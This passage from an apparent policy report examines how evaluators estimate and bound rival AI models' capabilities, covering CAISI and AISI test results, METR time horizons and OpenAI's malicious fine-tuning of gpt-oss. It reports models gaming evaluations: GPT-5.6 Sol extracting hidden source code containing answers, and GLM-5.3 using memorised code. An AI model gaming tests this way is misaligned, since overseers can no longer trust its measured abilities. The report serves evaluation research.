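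The case shows that such adaptation happens, but there's little evidence that ChatBIT was militarily useful. The fine-tuning set contained only 100,000 military dialogue records. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called this "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of tokens used to train most models and questioned what the researchers had achieved. Meta had an interest in playing down the case, and the comparison is not quite fair, since fine-tuning sets are always far smaller than the original training data. Even so, 100,000 records are more likely to teach a model military vocabulary than to improve its reasoning.

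The test results are weak as well. Reuters reported that ChatBIT outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as OpenAI's GPT-4. Cheung's analysis, published by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, helps explain the figure, which is a claim about Vicuna-13B, another adaptation of Llama. ChatBIT beat Vicuna on BLEU and ROUGE, which mainly count how many words and phrases an answer shares with a reference text. A model can score well on them by using the expected military terms, so the result doesn't show that ChatBIT had 90% of GPT-4's ability or that it would help an officer make a decision.

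Cheung takes a more favourable view. He points to questions on which ChatBIT gave fuller or more accurate answers than Vicuna, including one about the US Army Research Laboratory, and reports that its developers consider it ready for military question answering and operational support. But the developers chose these examples themselves. They did not say in their paper whether the armed forces had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities.

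Cheung also describes a project closer to a military task. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence company, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, while smaller learning programs made the rapid adjustments. In a simulation, this raised the jamming strategy's score by about 25 to 31%. That gain came from Llama and the smaller programs together, and the simulation doesn't show how the system would perform against a real radar.

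### What an outsider can see

Anyone can fine-tune open weights, so an evaluator can do it to look for the worst the model could do. But the evaluator lacks the rival's training material, which might include a realistic simulator that can score attempts for reinforcement learning. Public tests of Llama would not have revealed ChatBIT, a model fine-tuned from it, which became known because its developers published a paper.

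The owner of a closed model mainly controls its further training. Some owners sell fine-tuning as a service, but they decide what customers may do and can examine the data. Outsiders can't see the owner's own training, and they can test the result only once it reaches a product they can use. The training may leave few other signs. DeepSeek's two main training runs for R1 used 512 chips for less than 12 days in total. At roughly a kilowatt per chip, including cooling, the chips would draw about half a megawatt, which would be very hard to pick out from the electricity use of a large data centre.

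## How official evaluators estimate a rival's model, and what a dated score leaves out

A rival's private training may leave few signs, but outsiders can test the models it releases. DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026, and CAISI tested it the same month. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. That estimate depends on the tasks CAISI chose, how it ran the model and how it converted scores into months.

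### Nine benchmarks and a standard agent

CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud servers with the settings DeepSeek recommends, including maximum reasoning. To rule out mistakes in its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The table compares V4 Pro with two American models.

| Field | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
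|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software | SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience (expert-level problems) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 (visual puzzles) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
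| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 96% |
| All fields | CAISI's overall points | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

V4 Pro came within 7 percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine benchmarks. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three, which were the hacking challenges, PortBench, and ARC-AGI-2. Its hacking score is the least certain in the table, because CAISI ran only some of the challenges and estimated the full result statistically.

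For tasks that involve taking actions, CAISI used a plain scaffold, the ReAct agent in AISI's testing software, Inspect. It limited each attempt to 1 million weighted tokens on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and to 500,000 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI explains in its later assessment of GLM-5.2 that the weighted total is all the tokens the model writes, plus 23% of the distinct tokens it reads, plus 2% of all the tokens it reads, including repeats.

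These budgets are larger than they look. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record and the model writes half of them. After 280 steps, it has written 140,000 tokens and read about 280,000 distinct ones. Because it rereads the record at every step, it has processed about 39 million. The weighted total is 140,000 + 64,000 + 784,000, or just under 1 million. CAISI's budget therefore isn't directly comparable with one that counts every token equally. CAISI still acknowledges that its SWE-bench scores tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in instructions, scaffold and budget.

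### The scoring model

To combine the results, CAISI used a method from educational testing called item response theory. Exam candidates differ in ability and questions differ in difficulty, and the method estimates both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. CAISI treats the models as candidates and the tasks as questions. A model with capability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

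p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

When a model's capability, θ, equals a task's difficulty, δ, the model succeeds half the time. CAISI fitted θ and δ to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to each of the five fields. Because the method estimates task difficulty separately, it can estimate the capability of a model that has attempted only some of the tasks, though less precisely.

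CAISI reports capability in points, and a lead of 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro. That is 2.3 times 200, so its odds are 3^2.3, or about 12.5 times, as high. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. V4 Pro's odds are then 1 to 12.5, which means that it solves the task about 7% of the time. (CAISI's later reports describe the scale as a tenfold increase in odds per 400 points. That makes the ratio about 14, and the answer is still about 7%.)

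The gap in success rates depends on the difficulty of the task. The same 460-point gap implies that V4 Pro succeeds 89% of the time on tasks where GPT-5.5 succeeds 99% of the time, but only 42% of the time where GPT-5.5 succeeds 90% of the time. Suppose GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the tasks in the easy half of a benchmark and 20% in the hard half, for an average of about 60%. V4 Pro would solve 89% of the easy tasks and 2% of the hard ones, for an average of about 45%. A reader who saw only these averages would greatly underestimate the gap on tasks of medium difficulty.

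The model's main weakness is that it gives each system a single capability number, which implies that a task that is hard for one system should be hard for all. V4 Pro's results don't fit this well. It did about as well as Opus 4.6 or slightly better on the science and mathematics benchmarks and much worse on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. Opus 4.6's 199-point lead should, under the model, give it three times V4 Pro's odds of success on every task. A government worried about one field would learn more from that field's scores than from the overall number.

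### From points to months

CAISI found that V4 Pro performed similarly to GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. In an earlier evaluation, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in late 2025, CAISI published a table of scores and said the model remained behind leading American ones, but did not express the gap in months.

Converting a score gap into months depends on how fast the leader is improving. If V4 Pro was level with GPT-5, the American frontier had gained about 460 points in eight months, or nearly 60 a month. Had it improved twice as fast, the same 460 points would have been a lag of four months. A lag can therefore shrink while the difference in capability stays the same or grows. The blogger thezvi made this point in *On Kimi K3* about Moonshot's next major model. He guessed that it was about six months behind, a shorter lag than earlier Chinese models had, "but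 the months are denser now".

Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its own index of general capability. It described the average gap in points as similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart. Both descriptions can be right, because some closed model may have reached the open models' level only four months earlier, and the best closed models may have improved quickly since.

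Estimates of how far V4 Pro lags vary a lot, even though the weights are the same. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put it level with American models released about two months earlier. CAISI's results put it eight months behind. AISI, which tested only cyber skills, estimated a lag of five months on short tasks and a longer one on a simulated network.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

AISI gave V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 five attempts at each of 70 short cyber tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. It found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed comparably to Opus 4.6 and another American model from February. On "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. These two comparisons give the lag of four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September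 2025.

V4 Pro's result on the network doesn't fit that range. It didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and was not at the cyber frontier, so its lag on this test was probably more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because they come from a smaller set of tests. AISI also couldn't tell why models got stuck. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, either because it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan. The difference matters to a forecaster because a scaffold with better memory might fix the planning problem but probably wouldn't supply the missing skill.

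CAISI tested GLM-5.2 separately and also found its cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6. The two institutes used different tasks, so their agreement is more credible than either result alone. But they used the same software and cooperate closely, so they may have missed some of the same things. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025, which implies a lag of about six months.

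The joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026 gave no figure in months. UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most cyber-capable American models. They also used ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks and gets credit for intermediate stages. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 scored 32.2%, GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the final stage, at which attackers can run any code on the target, while the leading American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

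K3 got barely past the halfway point on average, but it completed one of its ten attempts, which the average doesn't show. The average is better for ranking K3 against other models, but a defender has more reason to worry about the complete run.

### Equal settings or the best settings

CAISI gave every model the same scaffold and weighted token budget so that their scores would be comparable. If a team instead spent three weeks improving V4 Pro's scaffold and a day on GPT-5.5's, the gap between the scores would partly reflect the difference in effort. As with ARC Prize's two harnesses, equal settings work for ranking models, but estimating the most a rival could do requires the best settings for its model.

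AISI prioritised comparability between models, and wrote that its setup "likely slightly underestimates open weight models' maximum capability" because it had not pursued elicitation or optimisations specific to them. AISI published no measurement of the shortfall, so "slightly" is a judgement. It also repeated the short-task test on its full set of 96 tasks with 50 million tokens, twenty times the original budget, and each open model still matched the same closed models as before. This suggests that the lag doesn't depend much on the token budget, but it doesn't show the open models' maximum capability, because the larger budget may have raised all the models' scores together.

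Equal treatment is also hard to define. CAISI gave each model the same number of weighted tokens, but V4 Pro's tokens cost less than those of many American models, so an equal budget in dollars would have let it work for longer. CAISI also made some adjustments for individual models. It ran GLM-5.2's mathematics tests with instructions that Z.ai had written. Without them, the scores were 5 to 10% lower. On one of those tests, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and V4 Pro 97.1%. CAISI presumably tested V4 Pro without those instructions, since its scores match those from before GLM-5.2 existed, so GLM-5.2's lead could easily be due to the wording of the instructions.

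CAISI tested versions of American closed models without external filters, which brought the test closer to measuring maximum capability. It didn't try to remove trained-in refusals from these models or from open-weight ones. Leaving the refusals in place probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's cyber scores, since the model never refused in CAISI's separate check of ten exploit tasks.

A different scaffold can change how models rank. In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security ran seven models inside its own system of four cooperating agents to find weaknesses in web applications built for the test. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the weaknesses per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. Both matched or beat all five commercial models, which came from Google, xAI and OpenAI. Each application environment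 had 14 weaknesses, so the difference between 93% and 86% is about one weakness. A Security didn't test Anthropic's models, and finding weaknesses in web applications is a much narrower task than attacking a whole network. The result shows that a Chinese model can match or beat US models on a task that matters to attackers when someone builds a system around it, but it doesn't overturn the official estimate of the lag.

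AISI gave a similar warning about its later tests of OpenAI's models on a better-defended network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports AISI as saying that better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person guiding the agent could all improve the results. AISI also found an error in the opposite direction, a faulty router setting that gave the models an easier start than intended. An evaluator may not know whether the errors that understate a model's ability are larger than those that overstate it.

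### Held-out tests and CAISI's critics

Three benchmarks account for most of the gap between V4 Pro and the frontier. Two of them, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, are held-out tests, whose tasks aren't public, so a developer can't easily train a model on them, either on purpose or by collecting web pages that contain the answers. CAISI found that V4 Pro looked roughly level with American models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, and worse on some that DeepSeek didn't report.

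GLM-5.2 shows a similar pattern. Z.ai placed the model's coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 75% and Opus 4.8 at 87% on the public SWE-bench Verified, a gap of 12 points. The gap was 19 points on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%.

Memory could explain some of the difference. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, to find flaws that testers had inserted into open-source programs. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original program can find the inserted flaw by comparison, without the skill the test is meant to measure. But Irregular has seen this in closed models too, so memory alone doesn't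 explain why Chinese models do worse on hidden tests. PortBench may require abilities in which they are weaker.

*NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), on the website Doolpa, describes a popular online thread that called the V4 Pro report "a hit piece" and objected that open-weight models can't prepare for tests that aren't public. That objection is weak, since closed models aren't supposed to be able to prepare for them either. A stronger one would be that CAISI runs Chinese models on its own servers but sends its tasks to American models through the companies' own or other cloud services, where the tasks could in principle leak. Nobody appears to have shown that such a leak has happened.

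CAISI replies that it committed to its benchmarks before it had the results. That means it couldn't have dropped a test because V4 Pro did well on it, but it could still have favoured tests that suit American models. It built PortBench and the hacking benchmark itself. ARC-AGI-2 is a useful check because an outside organisation, ARC Prize, made it, and V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 there too. It is therefore unlikely that CAISI invented the gap, although the gap's size depends on the weight CAISI gave these tests.

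The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* disputes the trend in CAISI's chart, which shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models. It notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda. The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, showed a fairly constant gap. Part of this disagreement may come from the scale. CAISI's points have no maximum, but percentages stop at 100, so the same difference in odds looks smaller as scores approach 100%. If the leader's odds of success are 12.5 times higher, it is 43 percentage points ahead when it scores 50% on a task, but only 10 percentage points ahead when it scores 99%.

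The same effect may explain an even smaller estimate of the gap. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis of LiveBench scores, in which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's scored 83.4. The 3% estimate doesn't contradict the eight-month one, because they measure different things and cover different DeepSeek models.

Artificial Analysis later changed what its index measures. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Chinese models fell slightly further behind on the benchmarks it added, such as one that measures how often a model makes things up. In November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the index and the leading American one scored 65. Some of that gap came from new American models and some from the change to the index, so comparing it with the old gap would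 mix the two effects.

### Stating how sure an estimate is

Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued in 2015, sets numerical ranges for the words American intelligence analysts use to express probability. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55 to 80%, and "very likely" means 80 to 95%. Analysts state their confidence separately as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of the evidence and reasoning. They may not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers tend to confuse them.

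CAISI also used a word of this kind when it judged that GLM-5.2 was "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release, but it didn't define the word. On the intelligence analysts' scale, "probably" would leave a 20 to 45% chance that another model was better, which may be more doubt than CAISI intended.

CAISI reports its scores with a margin of error, which for V4 Pro is 28 points either way. The margin reflects how precisely the available results determine the model's score. It doesn't account for what V4 Pro would have scored with a better scaffold, because CAISI tried only one. A reader can be very confident that V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 in CAISI's tests but much less confident about the most V4 Pro could do. A minister who sees only the margin can't tell which of these judgements it applies to.

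### How a dated estimate ages

A rank can go out of date almost at once. CAISI completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published it on 17 July (CAISI, 2026). Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day before, and a week later the two institutes reported that K3 performed better at cyber tasks. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that K3 ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis's index in July and ninth by mid-September. K3 fell because other companies had released better models, not because it had become less capable.

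For a government that relies on an old report, the more dangerous way it can go out of date is that somebody learns to get more from the same weights. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, is close to an example. Z.ai states in *GLM-5.3*, its description of the model, that it uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, that every gain came from further training, and that its scores on exploitation benchmarks more than doubled. In July, The Decoder had reported that GLM-5.2 never reached the final stage of ExploitBench. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Mythos Preview.

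A reader in July who took GLM-5.2's score as the limit of what its base model could support would have been badly wrong within two months. But the example has weaknesses. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and ran the tests itself, possibly under different conditions from the institutes'. A foreign ministry that had downloaded GLM-5.2 might not have been able to repeat Z.ai's training. By a strict definition, GLM-5.3 is also a new model, and evaluators treated it as one. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) notes that CAISI published a separate assessment of it on 17 September.

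Estimates of GLM-5.3's lag also differ. Mythos Preview came out about four months before GLM-5.3, so the ExploitBench result suggests a lag of roughly four months on that task. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on Epoch AI's broader cyber index.

Evaluators could directly measure how outdated an estimate has become by testing the same weights on the same tasks some months later, using the best methods then available. Rerunning the old scaffold alongside the new one would distinguish score changes due to better methods from those due to faults in the test. Open-weight models are well suited to this, yet neither institute appears to have published such a re-test of a rival's model. CAISI included V4 Pro in its July report on GLM-5.2, but the scores match those from May, including the incomplete hacking result, so it apparently reused them.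 AISI published results for V4 Pro about three months after the model's release, but it used different tasks, so the results cannot show whether the model had improved since CAISI's test.

GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench rose from 21.4% in CAISI's assessment of 8 July, with a standard error of 0.9 points, to 24.4% in the joint assessment of 23 July. The institutes don't explain the difference. A change in the settings or the scoring is more likely than a better method, because two weeks is a short time to invent one. Official evaluators have so far published many first measurements of rival models, but almost nothing on how those measurements change as the models age.

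## Whether an upper bound can be set

Without re-tests, nobody knows how much a rival's model has improved since it was first tested. A government that must plan anyway would like an upper bound, a level of capability it judges the model cannot exceed by a given date with given resources.

People who doubt that an upper bound exists may mean different things. They may mean that the bound is uncertain within a range, as when an analyst puts it between 5 and 66 hours of human work. They may mean that it is unknown, so the analyst can defend a minimum but no maximum. Or they may mean that there is no bound, and that a user with enough effort could get the model to do anything.

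No test result could establish that last claim, and it is false for fixed resources and a fixed date. A given stock of chips can process only so many tokens by December, and some tasks are out of reach at any realistic budget. For example, a 128-bit encryption key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and trying them all at a billion billion guesses per second would take about ten trillion years. Even this bound applies only to guessing the key, and an attacker might steal it instead.

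In practice, the upper bound is usually either uncertain or unknown, and it is easy to mistake a limit that can't be measured for no limit at all. A government can plan for the top of the range if the bound is uncertain, and has a reason to pay for better tests if it is unknown.

### What a failed test proves

To show that a model can't do something, testers would have to rule out every method, including those nobody has invented yet. One working method is enough to show that it can, so a pass is a lower bound on capability, provided that the model solved the task in the intended way and did not recall or copy the answer.

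Failed attempts put an upper limit on a model's success rate under the same conditions. If a model fails all of n independent attempts, testers can be 95% confident that its chance of success per attempt is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). AISI makes five attempts at each of its short cyber tasks, so the limit is 45% if all five fail. With 100 failed attempts, it falls to about 3%. But the limit applies only to the scaffold, tools and token budget the testers used, and repeating the test with a poor scaffold can't show how often the model would succeed with a good one.

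### When a test runs out of hard tasks

Failures still help place a model on a scale, and METR's time horizons show what happens when failures become rare. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR calculates them. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to do it, and runs the model on the task six times. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%.

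Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs both easy tasks that the model can solve and hard ones that it can't, so that it can place the model's ability between them. If the model solves nearly everything, its success-rate curve crosses 50% beyond most of the data, and the results on a few long tasks determine where. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that it had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only five of the 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more.

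The ranges around the estimates soon became very wide. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the interval as 8.5 to 55 hours, but METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks, so the top of that interval is a weak guide to the upper bound. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* extrapolated to 87 hours for the same model, and METR's tasks could hardly have shown whether that was too high.

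GPT-5.6 Sol added a different problem. When METR (2026) tested it in June, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
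| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

At 2,000 working hours a year, 11,400 hours is more than five years of work. After METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several of the long tasks that would have narrowed the range. The highest figure isn't a lower bound either, because stealing the answer shows some skill at breaking into a test environment but no skill at the task.

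METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, because Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend suggested this. Other evidence can therefore still help analysts set an upper bound when a test stops working. However, OpenAI supplied those other scores, and a foreign ministry would not give such scores to its rivals.

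In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes that Mythos Preview "broke" the measurement. METR requires success only half the time, and he argues that the same tasks could still measure plenty of further improvement if the model had to succeed 80% or 95% of the time. This is a reasonable point about reliability, and a military planner might care more about the 80% figure. But it helps less in setting a worst case, since an attacker who can retry may need only one success.

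Harder tasks can also restore some of the range that tests can measure. In November 2026, METR published an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse when the work required judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The lack of an upper bound was therefore partly due to a shortage of hard tasks, though Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in the update's title that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

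Even a precise time horizon would not apply directly to real operations. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data published by OpenAI and Google, that models complete much shorter tasks in those companies' own work than the benchmarks suggest. The human completion times used to calculate horizons are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in these times, as large as the usual variation between people, would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the hours themselves.

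### Pushing a model on purpose

Evaluators can try to make a model as dangerous as possible themselves, rather than wait to see what others get out of it. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning. They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and millions of dollars to spend on chip time, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

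They worked on the larger version of the model, gpt-oss-120b. They first rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to search the web while reasoning, using public and internal question sets and laboratory protocols into which another model had inserted errors. For cyber, they trained it on 264 hacking challenges in a working computer environment. It could also browse the web there, but they blocked sites that contained the solutions.

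The biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. But it beat OpenAI's closed model o3 on only one of the four internal benchmarks, by one point, and was still worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols. On four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3.

Training barely helped with cyber tasks. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and remained below o3's. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints. Wallace and colleagues think the model was held back mainly by general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in these areas. Neither learning from a stronger model's successful attempts nor choosing the best of several proposed actions at each step added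 more than four percentage points.

Repeated attempts were the main exception. Wallace and colleagues extrapolated from their results to estimate that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional challenges. They considered that feasible for a well-funded attacker searching published code for flaws, but risky on a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model stayed below "High" in both fields. OpenAI requires stronger safeguards at that level.

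This is much better evidence of a ceiling than an ordinary failed test, because a leading laboratory was trying to make the model succeed. But OpenAI wanted to release the model and judged the results itself. The bound also holds only for the assumed attacker and the methods of August 2025. A state could spend a hundred times as much. Wallace and colleagues list other possible shortcomings, including simple scaffolds and small training sets that contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They also did no further pretraining, which might have restored knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out.

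The result can't be assumed to hold for other models. Z.ai says that further training more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on exploitation benchmarks, whereas OpenAI's training hardly changed gpt-oss's scores. Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, but did not fine-tune those models in the same way, which they acknowledge underestimates the worst those models could do. A government that wants an upper bound for a rival's open-weight model would have to repeat the work on that model, and the assumed budget is small by the standards of defence spending.

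Outside evaluators rarely get enough time to try to set an upper bound on a model's capability. In September 2026, METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days, through a service that Anthropic controlled (METR, 2026).

### A safety margin and a date for the next test

If evaluators can't find the ceiling, they can assume that the model will improve by some amount and test it again before it is likely to have improved by more. The margin has to cover whatever the testers missed and whatever new methods will add before the next test:

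margin ≥ elicitation gap + (improvement per month × months between tests)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the testers missed 50 points on CAISI's scale and that better methods raise the same weights' score by 20 points a month. With six months between tests, the margin has to be at least 170 points. Testing every three months would reduce it to 110. The monthly gain matters more than the initial miss as time passes.

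Anthropic built this idea into the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The 2023 version called for new tests after every fourfold increase in effective training compute, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools, with a safety buffer larger than the fourfold interval. The 2024 version required a new assessment after six months' worth of improvements from fine-tuning and tools, which Anthropic measured in calendar time because it had no better way.

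A fourfold buffer may be too small. Most of the enhancements in Davidson and colleagues' survey improved performance on the tasks where they worked by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so a single good enhancement could exceed the buffer.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The current version centers on risk reports, which give the company's own assessment of how dangerous its models are, and roadmaps for improving its safeguards. Anthropic also dropped its earlier promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Regular reports can still reveal that a model has improved, but the consequence of exceeding the margin is now less definite.

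Other developers had weaker policies even before that change. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may appear unexpectedly, and that companies should keep checking their safeguards because better scaffolding can raise the threat even when the model stays the same. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% on the part that covers setting thresholds, risk analysis and evaluation. A company that matched the best company on each criterion in that part would have scored only 39%. The grades cover much more than safety margins, and they measure written commitments, which may differ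 from what companies do.

Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. A margin offers no protection if the company that set it can shrink it when it becomes inconvenient. A government might be similarly tempted to widen its margin when it wants a larger defence budget.

Forecasts are a poor guide to how wide a margin should be. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80% chance that it would be under 40 hours. By 5 March, she considered her software forecasts "much too conservative", because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Her forecast was for new models, which improve faster than old weights, but a margin for a rival's next model would have to allow for the same uncertainty.

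### Capping inference by the rival's chips

A rival can't run a model on chips it doesn't have, so an estimate of its chips puts a limit on its inference compute. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for each parameter the model uses. If a model uses 50 billion parameters per token, each token takes about 100 billion operations. A chip that achieves 200 trillion operations per second in practice can then process about 2,000 tokens per second, and 10,000 such chips can process about 1.7 trillion tokens a day, enough for about 17,000 attempts of 100 million tokens each. Storing text the model has already processed would raise the number of attempts.

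If each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds has an upper bound of k × p, even if the attempts influence one another. For a task with a one-in-a-million chance per attempt, 17,000 attempts have at most a 1.7% chance of producing a success. But p is hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million failures in a row, and a better scaffold could change p soon afterward.

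Time limits how many tokens a model can write in a single attempt, and more chips do little to raise that limit, because each step has to wait for the previous one. A model that writes 100 tokens per second can write about 8.6 million in a day and 260 million in a month. The limit rises if the rival finds ways to run the model faster.

The chip estimate doesn't need to be very accurate. On AISI's simulated network, progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the token budget. If a model gains six steps with each tenfold increase, it would gain fewer than two extra steps if the rival had twice as many chips as analysts thought. But this trend has no maximum of its own, and nobody has shown that it continues far beyond the budgets AISI tested.

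The cap also leaves out most other ways to improve a model. Better memory settings raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 while making the run cheaper, and R1's training used so few chips that no plausible estimate of China's stock would rule out a similar project. A rival may also rent chips abroad, buy them secretly or, like the hackers who used Claude Code, use another country's closed models. Counting chips therefore helps analysts estimate the limit on how often and how long a rival can run a model, but tells them little about how good the model is on each run.

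### Counting rules from arms control

Arms-control negotiators had a similar problem with missiles that carry several warheads. A satellite photograph can show a missile silo, but not how many warheads are on the missile inside. In the START treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union therefore agreed to count a set number of warheads for each type of missile. Every Soviet SS-18 counted as ten warheads, every American Trident II as eight and every Minuteman III as three, however many a particular missile was actually carrying.

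Analysts also tracked upload potential, the number of warheads a country could put back on missiles that carried fewer than they could hold. The United States later reduced its Minuteman III missiles to one warhead each. If every missile could still hold three, a force of 400 would have an upload potential of 800. The practical figure could be lower, because the air force would need enough spare warheads, suitable mountings and time to install them.

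Both sides had accepted the attributed numbers as conventions, and some were deliberately low. A bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead, although it could carry many bombs. Still, each side knew what the other would count, and inspectors could check that a missile carried no more warheads than its attributed number.

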